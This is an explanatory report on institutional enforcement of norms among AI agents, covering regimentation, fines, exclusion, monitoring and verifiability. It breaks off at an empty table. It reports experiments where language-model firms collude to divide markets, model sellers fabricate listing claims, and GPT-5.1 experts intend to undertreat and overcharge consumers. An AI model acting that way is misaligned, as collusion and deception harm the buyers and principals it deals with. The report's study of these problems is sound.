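# Enforcing norms among AI agents through institutions: conditions and limits

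## What norms, institutions and enforcement are

Norm enforcement among AI agents means getting many AI systems to follow rules when they deal with one another. An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions, usually one built on a language model. It acts for a principal, the person or organisation whose interests it serves. Agents with different principals can share a marketplace, a software platform or a resource such as electricity, and an action that benefits one principal may harm another. Developers can respond by training each agent to behave well. Enforcement instead relies on somebody outside the agents who watches what they do and penalises rule-breaking. Computer scientists have worked on this since the early 1990s, drawing heavily on economics and political science, and language-model agents that buy, sell and negotiate have renewed interest in it.

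### A mislabelled item

A selling agent lists a low-quality item as high quality. An informed buyer would pay 60 for it, but a buying agent that cannot inspect the goods before delivery pays 100. Unless someone has arranged otherwise, the seller's principal keeps the extra 40 it gained from the false listing, and the buyer's principal does not recover the 40 it overpaid.

A norm is a rule about what agents in a given setting must, may or must not do. In this case, the norm is that a seller must not list an item above its true quality. An institution is a standing arrangement of rules, roles and procedures that makes, monitors and applies norms. Here it is the marketplace platform, including its terms of sale, its complaints procedure and the people or programs that handle complaints. The enforcer is whoever judges an alleged violation and imposes the penalty. A platform may do this itself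 or leave it to a court or to the other traders. A penalty is a loss that the enforcer imposes because it has judged that a violation took place. Examples are a fine, a forfeited deposit, a lower rating and exclusion from the market. A seller's loss from a drop in demand is not a penalty, because no enforcer imposed it.

### Telling, blocking and fining

A platform that wants to stop false listings has roughly three options. It can write "do not overstate quality" into every selling agent's instructions and do nothing more. It can test each item and refuse to publish a listing that does not match the test. Or it can publish whatever sellers submit and fine sellers whose listings turn out to be false.

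Blocking a false listing is regimentation, which makes a violation impossible by removing the forbidden action from the agent's options. Fining the seller is enforcement, which leaves the violation possible but detects and penalizes it. With regimentation, nobody has to judge violations, because they cannot happen. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) describes it as working by controlling access to resources and to the channel through which agents communicate. It can therefore stop an agent from doing what is forbidden, but it cannot make the agent do what is required. For example, a platform cannot make a seller ship goods by refusing listings or any other action. *Governing Governance* (2017) adds that regimentation presupposes that someone can build the hard constraint, and that it allows no exceptions, even for a driver who ought to break the speed limit in an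 emergency.

The first drawback is the serious one for the mislabelled item. To block the listing, the platform has to know the quality of every item on sale before anyone buys it. A platform that fines sellers can wait until a buyer complains and then check only that item.

Blocking prohibited actions is more natural in some settings. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) proposes placing a physics-based model of a building between the equipment and the agents that control it, so that commands that break the rules are not executed. Ghoroghi points out that a fine works only to the extent that the agent values something the institution controls, whereas blocking a command does not depend on what the agent values. The paper is a research agenda and reports no trial, and Ghoroghi acknowledges that the model will have calibration errors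 and drifting sensors. It will therefore sometimes block permitted actions, which again raises the question of who audits it.

A bare instruction differs from both. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom (2005) shows why with a model called the Snatch Game. One household can put goods out for exchange, and a second household can either trade for them or grab them. If the second household holds a norm against snatching, Ostrom writes its utility from snatching as u = π − δ, where π is the material payoff and δ measures the guilt, or the shame in front of the neighbours, that the household feels when it breaks the norm. With her payoffs, the household refrains only if δ exceeds five units, and a smaller δ has no effect on its behaviour. In the marketplace the corresponding figure is 40. An instruction in an agent's prompt has to outweigh that gain by itself, and nobody can tell from its wording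 how much weight it carries.

Ostrom also argues that a norm works unaided only in a fairly stable community where every household teaches it and knows that the others do too. A small group that enjoys snatching, which the norm forbids, can undo years of this teaching. An open marketplace, where anyone can bring an agent built by anyone, starts without most of these conditions.

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence on language models. In a simulated market, pairs of competing language-model firms repeatedly chose how much of several goods to produce, and could profit by dividing the goods between them. With no rule against collusion, severe collusion appeared in 50% of runs. Adding a written prohibition to the prompt did not reliably reduce it. An institution that penalized firms on evidence of collusion, using a public "governance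 graph" of permitted states and sanctions, reduced the share to 5.6%. Each condition had 90 runs. The institution also made the rules and their consequences public, so the penalties may not account for the whole drop. But Ostrom's model would predict that a prohibition alone has little effect when δ is small.

### The six links

A fine changes what sellers do only after a sequence of events, each of which depends on the ones before it. For the mislabelled item, the sequence is as follows.

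1. There is a stated rule. "High quality" has to have a meaning that the seller could have known in advance. If the platform never defined its grades, the seller's principal can reply that the item was high quality by the seller's own standard, and the complaint goes no further.
2. Someone observes the breach. The buying agent, or a person who opens the parcel, has to notice that the item falls short of the listing. Where buyers cannot tell good from bad even after delivery, no complaint arrives and the enforcer has nothing to work on.
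3. Someone attributes the breach to an agent. The platform has to connect the listing with a particular seller that it can still reach. A seller that has closed its account and opened another has escaped, even though everyone agrees that the listing was false.
4. The enforcer reaches a judgement. The buyer may have damaged the item, or swapped it for a worse one before complaining. An enforcer that cannot sort true complaints from false ones must either dismiss them all or punish some honest sellers.
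5. The penalty lands. A fine of 80 against an account that holds nothing is a number in a database.
6. Conduct changes. If the selling agent keeps no memory from one sale to the next, and its principal treats fines as a running cost, the next low-quality item goes up with the same label.

*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026), the conceptual companion to the market experiment, gives a similar list of what an institution for agents has to specify: who can act, what others can observe, which actions incur costs, and how the institution records and reviews evidence. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) sets out a model that separates the later links, which are easy to confuse. The model keeps norms and their associated sanctions in one store and the history in another, with separate entries for the decision to sanction, the execution of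 the sanction and its outcome. A platform that logged only its decisions could count the fines it had issued, but it couldn't tell whether sellers had paid them or changed their listings afterwards.

Losses build up across the steps of enforcement. Suppose the platform has a clear rule, and that observation, attribution, judgement and collection each succeed nine times in ten, independently of one another. Then 0.9⁴, or about 66 in every 100 mislabelled sales, end in a fine that somebody pays. If attribution instead works one time in ten and the other three steps always work, the figure is 10 in 100, and hiring better inspectors will not raise it. A larger fine can make up for some of the missed violations, unless one of the steps never succeeds.

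Much of the technical effort has gone into observing what agents do. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* groups the proposals by who monitors the agents. If agents monitor one another, each agent's programmer has to build in the monitoring and sanctioning, which a platform open to any agent can hardly count on. A single central monitor avoids this problem but becomes slow as the number of agents grows, so other researchers have spread the work over several institutional monitors. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, reviewing this literature, call monitoring a persistent bottleneck in open systems, where no one sees everything the agents do.

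### Where the ideas come from

In an early formal treatment, *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) considered a building with a hundred or so mobile robots, each with its own programmer. A central controller would be overwhelmed by requests to settle conflicts, and negotiating at every encounter would take up the robots' time. They instead proposed "social laws", an idea that Moses and Tennenholtz had already made explicit. Designers would fix these laws in advance, such as a rule to keep to the right of the path.

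They worked the idea out on a grid of n rows and n columns. One law sends every robot along a single snaking route through all the squares. This prevents collisions, but a robot may need on the order of n² steps to reach a nearby square. A more efficient law, for cases with fewer robots than rows, gets each robot to any goal within 4n steps and leaves it some choice of path. They wanted a law strict enough to protect each robot's plans from the others but loose enough to leave room for planning. Finding such a law is NP-complete in their general model, so no known method is quick in every large case.

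In that model, a social law is a set of pairs (a, φ), each of which forbids action a in any state where condition φ holds. A forbidden action has no next state, so the model cannot represent violations. Shoham and Tennenholtz state that the guarantee against collisions holds provided that all the programmers abide by the law. Tennenholtz (1998) later observed that when different designers build the agents, some laws may be irrational to follow. For example, the seller of the mislabelled item has a reason to ignore the law, because its designer's client gains 40 by doing so.

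Researchers who study normative multi-agent systems treat a norm as an explicit object in the system that agents can represent, reason about and, in many designs, break. The field had its own symposium by 2005, the date of *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, a collection from AISB, a British society for AI research, with an introduction by Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen. Norms in this literature also have a life cycle. Designers or agents create a norm, it spreads among agents, and enforcement then encourages agents to adopt it and comply.

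Electronic institutions implement these ideas in software. *An Integrated Development Environment for Electronic Institutions* (2005) describes an electronic institution in terms of four elements: the messages agents may exchange and in which roles, the activities or "scenes" in which they meet, the routes between scenes, and the rules about what their actions commit them to. In *AMELI*, Esteva, Rosell and colleagues (2004) built a program that can run any institution specified in this form. Outside agents never address one another directly. Each has a "governor", a program that forwards its messages to the scene's manager, which checks them against the protocol and either passes them on or rejects them. In their example, a market where buyers and sellers both submit prices, a buyer tries to demand 0 units at 18 euros. The scene manager rejects the message as invalid, and the governor informs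 the buyer that its action failed.

This is regimentation, and it covers only part of what happens in the market. When a buyer accepts an offer, the buyer's governor adds an obligation to pay to a list and deletes it once the buyer has paid. The filter can't make the buyer pay, so non-payment has to be handled with a fine or some other consequence. The filter also would not catch the mislabelled item. A message offering a high-quality item for 100 is well formed, and the scene manager only checks that messages follow the protocol. It doesn't check what is in the parcel.

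Ghoroghi complains that recent work on language-model agents has been rebuilding parts of this tradition with little reference to it. That is less true of Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, who cite both social laws and AMELI as forerunners.

### Writing the seller's rule in full

A designer who wants to know whether a rule is complete enough to enforce can use a scheme from political science. In 1995 Crawford and Ostrom, in *A Grammar of Institutions*, described institutions as enduring regularities of human action in situations that rules, norms, shared strategies and the physical world structure. They broke the statements behind those regularities into five components: who, must or may, do what, when, or else. The *Institutional Grammar 2.0 Codebook* (2020) also gives the object of the action a place of its own. The seller's rule then looks like this:

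| Component | In the seller's rule |
|---|---|
| Attributes (who) | Any selling agent on the platform |
| Deontic (must, must not, may) | must not |
| Aim (the action) | list |
| Object (what the action applies to) | an item |
| Conditions (when) | when the stated grade is above the item's true quality, |
| Or else | or else the platform fines the agent. |

Without its last row, the "or else", the statement is what Crawford and Ostrom call a norm. Computer scientists also use "norm" for statements that include a penalty. Removing the "must not" as well, and rewording the statement to describe what sellers do ("selling agents list items at their true grade"), makes it a shared strategy, which describes how agents behave but gives nobody grounds for complaint when one of them stops. An instruction in a prompt usually has every component except the "or else".

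*The Grammar of Institutions* (2008), a critique with almost the same title, objects that little besides the "or else" separates rules from norms in this scheme, and that one can always assume some "or else" outside routine behaviour. For example, buyers who feel cheated may take their business elsewhere even if no rule tells them to. The objection seems fair as a point about classification, but a designer still has reason to care whether anyone has the job of imposing the consequence.

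The codebook treats the "or else" as a second statement nested inside the first, with its own components. In this case, the platform must fine the seller when it has judged that the seller broke the rule. This statement also needs an "or else", because a platform that earns commission on every sale may prefer not to fine a seller who sells a lot. The seller's duty to pay needs one too. *Governing Governance* describes a similar sequence on a train, where a passenger without a ticket owes a fine and the guard removes anyone who refuses to pay. Every step except the last depends on the violator doing something. The guard can remove the passenger, and the platform can close the seller's account, without their cooperation, so a system of fines like this ultimately relies on some regimentation.

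## When a penalty deters a violation

A platform that can collect a fine still has to decide how large to make it. The usual starting point is the economics of crime. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) assumes that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what they could get by using the same time and resources elsewhere. On this view, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but different costs and benefits. This makes the approach attractive for AI agents, whose motives an outside enforcer usually cannot inspect.

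### The size of the fine

Becker writes the expected utility of an offence as

EU = pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y),

where Y is the offender's income from the offence, f is the punishment expressed in money and p is the probability of conviction. If the offender is risk-neutral, meaning that only its average income matters to it, U(Y) is simply Y and the right-hand side comes to Y − pf. Let Y₀ be the income from honest conduct. The offence then pays only if Y − pf is greater than Y₀. Writing g for the gain, Y − Y₀, and S for the penalty, the enforcer deters the violation when

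pS ≥ g.

Suppose an agent gains 10 from a violation and the enforcer penalises one violation in four, so p = 0.25. The deterrence condition then requires a penalty S of at least 40. A fine of 10 would cancel the gain only when the enforcer caught the violator, so cheating would still earn 7.5 on average.

The probability p is the chance that every step works, from noticing the breach to collecting the money. For the mislabelled item, a penalty of 61 is enough if each of the four steps works nine times in ten, but it has to be 400 if attribution works only one time in ten and the other three steps always work. Any refund the platform takes from the seller counts towards these figures, because S is everything the violator loses when the enforcer acts.

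A penalty of 1,000 imposed on one violation in a hundred has the same expected value as a penalty of 40 imposed on one in four, so a risk-neutral agent would treat them alike. Becker shows that a risk-averse agent responds more to a given percentage increase in the penalty than to the same percentage increase in its probability, and that the reverse is true of an agent that likes risk. Judges commonly held that certainty of detection matters more than severity, which in his model implies that offenders like risk, at least over the range of punishments they face. The early statistical studies he cites, which covered seven serious crimes in American states, mostly supported the judges' view. A platform would need similar estimates for each model it admits before it could assume that doubling the fine makes up for halving the inspections.

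Inspection costs money, while a fine only moves money from one party to another. Becker therefore concludes that if offenders are risk-neutral, the cheapest policy is to push p, the probability of punishment, close to zero and make the penalty very large. One obstacle is that the violator may not own enough to pay the penalty, a problem that grows when the agent acts for someone else. Another is that enforcers make mistakes.

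### Penalties on honest agents

Let e be the probability that the enforcer penalises an agent that complied. An honest agent now loses eS on average, so honesty has become less attractive too. The agent compares a violation, which brings g − pS, with compliance, which brings −eS, and complies if

(p − e)S ≥ g.

If the false-positive rate e is 0.05 and the other numbers are unchanged, the penalty has to rise from 40 to 50. Each honest agent then loses an average of 2.5 a round to mistaken penalties. If honest trade is worth 5 a round, that loss is half its value, and some honest agents may do better by leaving the market.

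At the smallest penalty that deters, the honest agent's average loss is ge/(p − e), which depends on the ratio of e to p. If an enforcer checks a tenth as many cases, chosen at random, both probabilities fall tenfold. The necessary penalty rises to 500, and an honest agent incurs it about once in 200 rounds, so the average loss is still 2.5 a round. If the enforcer instead accepts weaker evidence, p might rise to 0.4 and e to 0.2. It then catches more violators and the necessary penalty stays at 50, but honest agents lose an average of 10 a round instead of 2.5.

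*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated marketplace where language-model sellers wrote their own listings. The platform saw only complaints, some of which came from satisfied buyers by mistake. Under a strong penalty proportional to complaints, honest sellers kept 91% of their sales. They kept all of their sales when the platform penalised only the part of a seller's complaint rate above a threshold, set slightly higher than the normal rate of mistaken complaints. However, this threshold also lets a calculating seller lie a little without being penalised.

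### Exclusion and the last round

Many platforms punish by closing an account. Exclusion costs a seller the trade it would have done later, so its force depends on how much later trade there is. Let v be the value of honest trade per round and δ, a number between 0 and 1, the weight the seller puts on the next round relative to this one. If the enforcer excludes the seller after the current round, the seller loses δv + δ²v + δ³v and so on, which sums to δv/(1 − δ). Exclusion deters a violation when

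g ≤ pδv/(1 − δ).

With v = 5, g = 10 and p = 0.25, the right-hand side is 11.25 at δ = 0.9, so exclusion deters cheating. At δ = 0.8 it is 5, so the seller cheats. The crossover is at δ = 8/9, or about 0.89. δ can also be read as the chance that trading continues for another round. The seller then expects ten rounds at δ = 0.9 but only five at δ = 0.8, when it has too little to lose from exclusion to be deterred.

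False positives do more damage here than they do with fines. A mistaken exclusion ends an honest seller's trade for good, which lowers the value of the account that the threat relies on. If the enforcer wrongly excludes honest sellers with probability e each round, an honest account is worth v/(1 − δ(1 − e)), and the condition becomes

g ≤ (p − e)δv/(1 − δ(1 − e)).

At δ = 0.9 and e = 0.05, the right-hand side drops from 11.25 to about 6.2. Exclusion no longer deters cheating, even though the enforcer catches as many cheats as before, and δ would have to rise to about 0.95 for exclusion to deter again. The platform could increase a fine, but it cannot increase this penalty because the exclusion is already permanent.

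The argument also fails if everyone knows which round is the last. In that round the seller has no later trade to lose, so it cheats. Buyers who foresee this refuse to trade in the last round, so a seller excluded after the round before it loses nothing. The seller therefore cheats in that earlier round too, and buyers refuse that trade as well. The same reasoning continues back to the first round. *Acquired Cooperation in Finite-Horizon Games* (Milchtaich and Weiss, 2002) states the general result that when a game like the prisoner's dilemma is repeated any finite number of times, the only equilibrium outcome is that all players defect throughout. (An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone.) The paper also describes a way to avoid this result, in which past cooperation makes defection steadily less attractive.

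This depends largely on the buyers' foresight. If buyers kept trading regardless, a seller with the numbers above and no discounting would cheat only in the last four rounds, because before then its account would be worth too much to risk.

Experimenters can remove the last-round problem by not telling agents when the game will end. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues note that Lin and colleagues (2024), whose simulated market they set out to replicate, did this in a game of 50 rounds. But a principal who plans to close its seller account on Friday knows when the last round is. The platform needs a penalty it can still collect from that seller on Friday, such as a fine or a deposit it holds until buyers have had time to complain.

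### Noisy monitoring and enforcement by strangers

So far we have assumed that a single enforcer watches for violations and imposes the penalty. The theory of repeated games describes when the players can do this themselves. Its central results, known as folk theorems, are roughly that very patient players can sustain in equilibrium any combination of average payoffs the game allows, as long as each player gets more than the worst the others could force on it. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994) extended this to players who never see one another's actions and share only a noisy public signal of what happened.

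The main extra assumption is that one player's deviations can be distinguished statistically from another's using the signal. Suppose two agents jointly run a delivery service, and customers see only the results. If carelessness by the packing agent leads to broken goods and carelessness by the routing agent leads to late ones, it becomes clear from the complaints over time which agent is at fault. But if both kinds of carelessness lead to late deliveries at the same rate, they can't be told apart, however much data there is. This is the same attribution problem as before, and making the agents more patient does not solve it.

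Wolitzky (2022) explains in *Cooperation in Large Societies* why the usual assumptions become less realistic as the number of players grows. Players may be patient, but not relative to the size of the population. Each knows how its own partner behaved but little about anyone else, so there is no common public record. Nor is it realistic to assume that every player in a large group is rational. All of this seems at least as true of a marketplace open to anyone's agent.

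Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, asked whether strangers could enforce cooperation. In the model, as Pei (2023) describes it in *Lecture 16*, an even number of players are paired at random each round. Two players who cooperate get 1 each, and two who defect get 0. If only one defects, it gets 1 + g and its partner gets −l. Players don't learn whom they have met or what happened in other pairs. Under Kandori's strategy, each player cooperates until it sees a defection and defects against everyone from then on.

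Defection then spreads from player to player and eventually reaches the one who started it. If one of four traders cheats when g = 1, it gets 2 in that round, and its victim becomes a defector. In the next round, the two defectors meet each other with probability 1/3 and get nothing. Otherwise each meets a trader who is still cooperating, the cheat gets 2 again, and all four defect from then on. At δ = 0.7, the cheat's discounted total is about 3.2, less than the 3.3 it would get by cooperating throughout, but at δ = 0.6 it gets 3.0 by cheating and only 2.5 by cooperating.

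The strategy works only if victims are willing to retaliate against innocent strangers. A trader who has just met its first defector can reasonably think that few others have defected, and continuing to cooperate slows the spread and protects its own future trade. Kandori's theorem therefore requires l, the loss from cooperating with a defector, to be large enough that the victim will not risk it. Pei points out that the required loss becomes implausibly large as the population grows. The strategy is also fragile, because one defection eventually destroys all cooperation. Fudenberg and Wolitzky observe in *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement* that the classic models, including Kandori's, leave out noise, but in a market of language-model agents a single misread message could count as a defection.

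Ellison (1994) solved part of this problem. In his version, everyone sees a random number after each round, and a high enough number works as an amnesty that returns all players to cooperation. A victim then has less reason to hold back from punishing, because the spread of defection will soon stop anyway. With enough patience, this works for any positive g and l, and it survives small independent mistakes. He also showed that the random number is not necessary. Players who always defect remain a problem, because a trader who suspects that many others are like this may see no point in cooperating again after an amnesty.

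Retaliation is harder to motivate in buying and selling than in the prisoner's dilemma, where a player who retaliates at least avoids being cheated or exploits its partner. After a buyer meets one bad seller, the next is probably honest, so refusing to buy probably means giving up a good purchase. She therefore keeps buying, and nobody punishes the cheat. Deb and González-Díaz found a way around this in *Enforcing social norms* (2019), for large communities of patient players who cannot communicate. As Pei describes their construction, sellers are honest for a long time, then all deliberately deliver poor work for a period, then return to honesty for good. Cheated buyers wait until the bad period to stop buying, when they lose nothing by refusing. Independently built agents seem unlikely to arrive at this scheme unless somebody writes it into all of them.

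These theorems prove that cooperation is possible under their assumptions, but not that agents will reach it. Universal defection is also an equilibrium in each of these models, because a player gains nothing by cooperating if its partners will defect whatever it does. The theory also applies equally to cooperation that a regulator would oppose, such as two firms using the threat of retaliation to maintain an agreement to divide a market at their customers' expense.

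Institutions have a larger role in Kandori's other main result. If each agent carries a label, such as a reputation, membership or licence, that changes systematically with conduct, the community can achieve any mutually beneficial outcome. In a related result, Wolitzky finds that collective retaliation becomes unreliable once the model allows for a small amount of incomplete information about the players. Communities then need sanctions aimed at particular individuals, which require a lot of information and communication, and someone to keep the records.

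### Gains per round and detection per window

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues designed the institution for their market experiment around a version of the deterrence condition, pS ≥ Δπ. Here Δπ is the extra profit a firm makes in one round by colluding instead of competing, p is the probability that the evidence triggers escalation within the monitoring window, and S is the expected loss that follows, in fines and in profit lost during any suspension.

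The two sides of the inequality cover different lengths of time. Δπ is the gain from one round of collusion, while p is the chance of detection over the whole window. The paper describes the inequality as sufficient for deterrence, but that is right only if the window is a single round or the firm colludes only once in it. Suppose that Δπ = 10, the window lasts five rounds, p = 0.5 and the penalty S = 40. The expected penalty is 20, which exceeds 10, so the inequality holds. But a firm that colludes in all five rounds gains 50 and comes out 30 ahead on average.

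There are two ways to put both sides in the same units. If the enforcer examines the evidence once, at the end of a window of W rounds, the condition is pS ≥ WΔπ, ignoring discounting. In the example, S must be at least 100. If the enforcer can act in any round and collusion stops when it does, the condition is hS ≥ Δπ, where h is the chance of detection per round. A 50% chance of detection over five rounds corresponds to an h of about 0.13, so S must be at least about 77.

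The correction matters for the paper's penalty schedule, which starts with a warning that carries no fine and then moves to fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. If collusion accounts for a fifth of a firm's profit, a fine at the top rate cancels five rounds of extra profit, while one at the lowest rate cancels fewer than two, unless the minimum applies. The error affects how a designer should set penalties elsewhere, but not the measured fall in collusion, which does not depend on the inequality.

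### Whether the condition applies to language models

Becker's offender knows roughly what the punishment is and takes it into account. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues make a similar assumption about AI agents, which they treat as black boxes that adapt to incentives. For a language-model agent, this assumption involves three premises, each open to objection: that the agent notices the penalty, connects it with what it did, and gives weight to future losses.

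An agent can notice only what reaches its input. If a platform debits a fine from the principal's account but the agent's prompt doesn't mention it, the agent will list the next item as before. Designers can fix this by stating the penalty in the prompt, as Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues did with a notice in every round, though whether agents register such notices is a separate empirical question. The principal may also notice the fine and change the agent's instructions, in which case the agent's own response matters less.

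An agent that sees its sales fall may not attribute the drop to its own lies. Yang and colleagues tested this with four language models, none of them among the strongest of 2026. Adding a reputation penalty to the market barely changed how much the sellers fabricated. They fabricated less when the researchers also sent a short note to any seller whose score had dropped in the previous round, telling it to watch its reputation and sales and to reconsider whatever might have hurt them. In the version where the lesson stayed in memory, the share of sellers' added claims that were false fell by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 points in the other two.

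Yang and colleagues interpret this as self-interest, since sellers who could lie without penalty went on lying. But no group received the same note without a penalty, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the loss from the effect of being told to think about it. They also report that a note repeated in every round made sellers honest even where lying carried no penalty, which suggests that wording alone can have a large effect. The safer conclusion is that a penalty that would deter a calculating seller may have little effect on a language model until the prompt links the penalty to the violation.

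The remaining premise concerns δ. For a person or a firm, δ reflects patience and the prospect of further business. A language-model agent may exist for a single task and keep no record of earlier tasks, and it may not weigh a loss next month the same way from one prompt to the next. When Yang and colleagues explained in every prompt that lying damages reputation and that lost reputation reduces sales, sellers under the penalty often wrote about correcting themselves, yet roughly half of the claims they added were still false. Without a lasting memory of the note, sellers lied less while their scores were falling and went back to lying once the scores recovered. In the exclusion formula, this pattern looks like a δ that changes with the latest score.

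The condition may be useful even if agents don't calculate anything. Becker denied that his approach assumes perfect knowledge or lightning-fast calculation. If principals keep the agents that earn money and rewrite or replace the ones that run up fines, the remaining agents may behave as though they had weighed the loss. This seems plausible where fines are frequent and principals watch their accounts. It is much less plausible for the rare, very large penalties that Becker's cheapest policy relies on, because most principals will never have seen one when they decide which agent to keep.

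## What counts as a verifiable outcome

The chance p that a violation ends in a penalty depends on what the enforcer can find out, and the enforcer often knows less than the traders do. An outcome is observable to a trader if that trader can tell what happened. It is verifiable if the enforcer can also establish what happened well enough to act on it. It is attributable if the enforcer can trace it to one agent's conduct rather than to another agent's or to bad luck.

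### Four cases

Suppose a buying agent pays for a data file and complains that it never arrived. If sellers deliver through the platform, the platform can check its log to see what arrived and who sent it, and can compare the file's fingerprint, a short code computed from the contents, with the one in the order. If the seller sends the file directly, the buyer still knows whether it arrived, but the platform has only the two parties' conflicting statements. Whether an outcome is verifiable therefore depends partly on how the platform arranges the trade. A matching fingerprint shows that the buyer received the promised file, but not that the data in it are accurate.

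Product quality is harder to judge. The buyer can see that the mislabelled item is poor, and an inspector can confirm this for the platform, but the platform still can't tell whether the seller sent it that way or the buyer damaged it. A photograph taken by the courier on collection would help more than a better inspector, because it would show the item's condition before the buyer received it.

Medical advice is a credence good, meaning that the buyer cannot judge its quality even after receiving it. Suppose a patient follows an agent's recommendation, pays for an expensive treatment and recovers. She cannot tell whether a cheaper treatment would have worked, so she has no grounds for complaint even if the agent recommended the expensive one to earn a commission. If she does not recover, the cause may be bad advice or an illness that is hard to treat. A panel of doctors could review her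 records, but that costs money and the doctors may disagree.

Two selling agents can divide a market without exchanging messages. Each stops offering goods in the other's region, and prices rise in both. This is visible in the sales data, but each seller can say it left a region where it was losing money, and there are no messages to disprove it. If the norm forbids agreements, the enforcer may never be able to prove there was one. The enforcer could instead forbid the pattern, such as two sellers each holding over 90% of one region for six months while selling nothing in the other. That is verifiable, but it also catches sellers that specialised for innocent reasons. Because neither seller can produce the pattern alone, the enforcer has to penalise both or neither.

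### Penalising only what is measured

A platform that can verify only part of what sellers do might apply penalties only to that part. This can be worse than having no penalties at all. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) shows this with a model of a contractor who remodels a home.

The contractor divides his time between care, such as attention to detail, which nobody can measure, and finishing on schedule, which the homeowner can measure. Careless work is worth nothing to her, even if it is finished on time. How burdensome he finds the work depends only on his total hours, and he is willing to work up to a certain number of hours for a fixed wage. Up to that limit, he doesn't mind how he divides his time, so he will divide it as the homeowner wishes.

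Now she adds a bonus for finishing on time. The contractor puts effort into both punctuality and care only if the last hour spent on each earns him the same amount. Care earns no bonus, so any bonus for punctuality leads him to spend all his hours on punctuality, and the job becomes worthless. The best contract in this model has no bonus, even if the contractor is indifferent to risk. A fine for lateness has the same effect. A platform that fines late files but ignores errors in them gives the selling agent a reason to skip the error check.

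The all-or-nothing result comes from assuming that every hour spent on one task is taken from the other. An AI agent can often do more of both if its principal pays for more computing, although many principals will set a limit. Some tasks also help each other. A seller that must keep a source for every claim, in case the platform asks, will probably write more accurate listings too. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that there is more reason to reward the measured task when tasks help each other in this way. Their model also assumes that the agent does some unmeasured work without being paid for it. For a language-model agent, that willingness would have to come from its training and instructions.

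They suggest that an employer who pays by the piece can also monitor quality or restrict the activities that compete with the unmeasured work (regimentation, in this report's terms). The employer can also separate the tasks, giving the measurable ones to one worker and the rest to another. For instance, a platform could fine the seller for late delivery and pay a separate inspecting agent a flat fee to check the data.

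### A market for credence goods

Experiments on credence goods show what happens when an enforcer can verify one aspect of a service but not another. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) reports one with 936 human participants. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) tests agents built on GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, in almost the same market.

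Each consumer has a problem that is big or small with equal probability, and only an expert can tell which. A cheap treatment costs the expert 2 and solves only small problems, while an expensive one costs 6 and solves both kinds. A solved problem is worth 10 to the consumer and an unsolved one is worth nothing, but the consumer pays either way. Four experts each post a price for each treatment, in whole numbers from 1 to 11. Each of four consumers then picks an expert or receives 1.6 for staying out of the market.

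An expert can cheat by undertreating (giving the cheap treatment for a big problem), overtreating (giving the expensive treatment for a small problem), or overcharging (giving the cheap treatment but billing for the expensive one). An undertreated consumer knows that her problem remains. With the other two kinds of fraud, her problem is solved, but she can't tell from that whether the bill is fair.

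Erlei and Meub compared three sets of rules. With no institution, the expert may do any of these things. Under "verifiability", the consumer can see which treatment was given and the expert must charge the posted price for it, so the expert cannot overcharge. Under "liability", the expert must solve the problem and so cannot undertreat.

### Why the theory predicts prices of 3 and 7

Seeing which treatment she got does not tell the consumer whether she needed it. But she knows the costs, so she can work out the expert's profit on each treatment from the posted prices. A self-interested expert gives every consumer whichever treatment earns it more. If both earn the same it has no reason to lie, and the theory assumes that it is then honest. Competition pushes the profit down to 1, the lowest whole number that beats earning nothing. An expert then has three options:

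- It can post 3 and 7, which earn it 1 each. The consumer gets the right treatment and pays 5 on average, so she expects 10 − 5 = 5.
- It can make the expensive treatment more profitable and always give that one, at a price of 7. The consumer expects 10 − 7 = 3.
- It can make the cheap treatment more profitable and always give that one, at a price of 3. This solves half of all problems, so the consumer expects 5 − 3 = 2.

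Consumers go to the expert that posts prices of 3 and 7, and the others have to match those prices. Total income is then 24 a round, 5 for each consumer and 1 for each expert. With no institution, a self-interested expert always gives the cheap treatment and charges the higher of its two prices. Consumers will not accept an expert's higher price if it is above 3, and total income falls to 12. Under liability, the theory predicts that every consumer pays 5, whatever her problem, and total income is again 24.

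In theory, an institution that verifies only the treatment does as well as one that guarantees a cure, because prices can remove the expert's incentive to choose the wrong treatment. This requires consumers to infer the expert's motives from its prices.

### What the GPT-5.1 agents did

Erlei and Meub either gave the experts no objective in the prompt or told them to maximise their own payoff, to care only about fairness between themselves and the consumer, or to maximise the combined payoff of the two. They ran 50 one-shot markets for each combination of rules and objective, and 15 markets of 16 rounds each for the combinations without liability. In half of the longer markets consumers could recognise an expert they had dealt with before, but they never learned how it had treated others.

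In one-shot markets with no institution, experts with no objective and self-interested experts always intended to give the cheap treatment and charge the higher price. Consumers avoided both groups, as well as the fairness-minded experts, who mostly intended to be honest but charged too much. Only the experts that maximised the combined payoff attracted customers, and their average prices of 2 and 6 did not cover their costs.

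Verifiability did not produce the predicted reasoning. Self-interested experts posted average prices of 5 and 9, which should signal honesty because they earn the same profit on both treatments, but no consumer went to them. Experts with no objective posted averages of 4 and 7, which make the cheap treatment more profitable, and every consumer went to them. At those prices a consumer should expect to be undertreated and to earn 1 on average, less than the 1.6 for staying out. The consumers seem to have considered how low the prices were, not what they implied about the expert. Those who refused the equal-profit prices avoided being cheated only by chance, since the self-interested experts intended to cheat anyway.

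Over 16 rounds the experts cut their prices and most consumers started buying, but fraud did not decline. The table shows averages for markets in which consumers could not recognise individual experts, alongside the human results from Dulleck and colleagues.

| Rules and experts | Consumers who bought | Big problems undertreated | Average price paid | Total income per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
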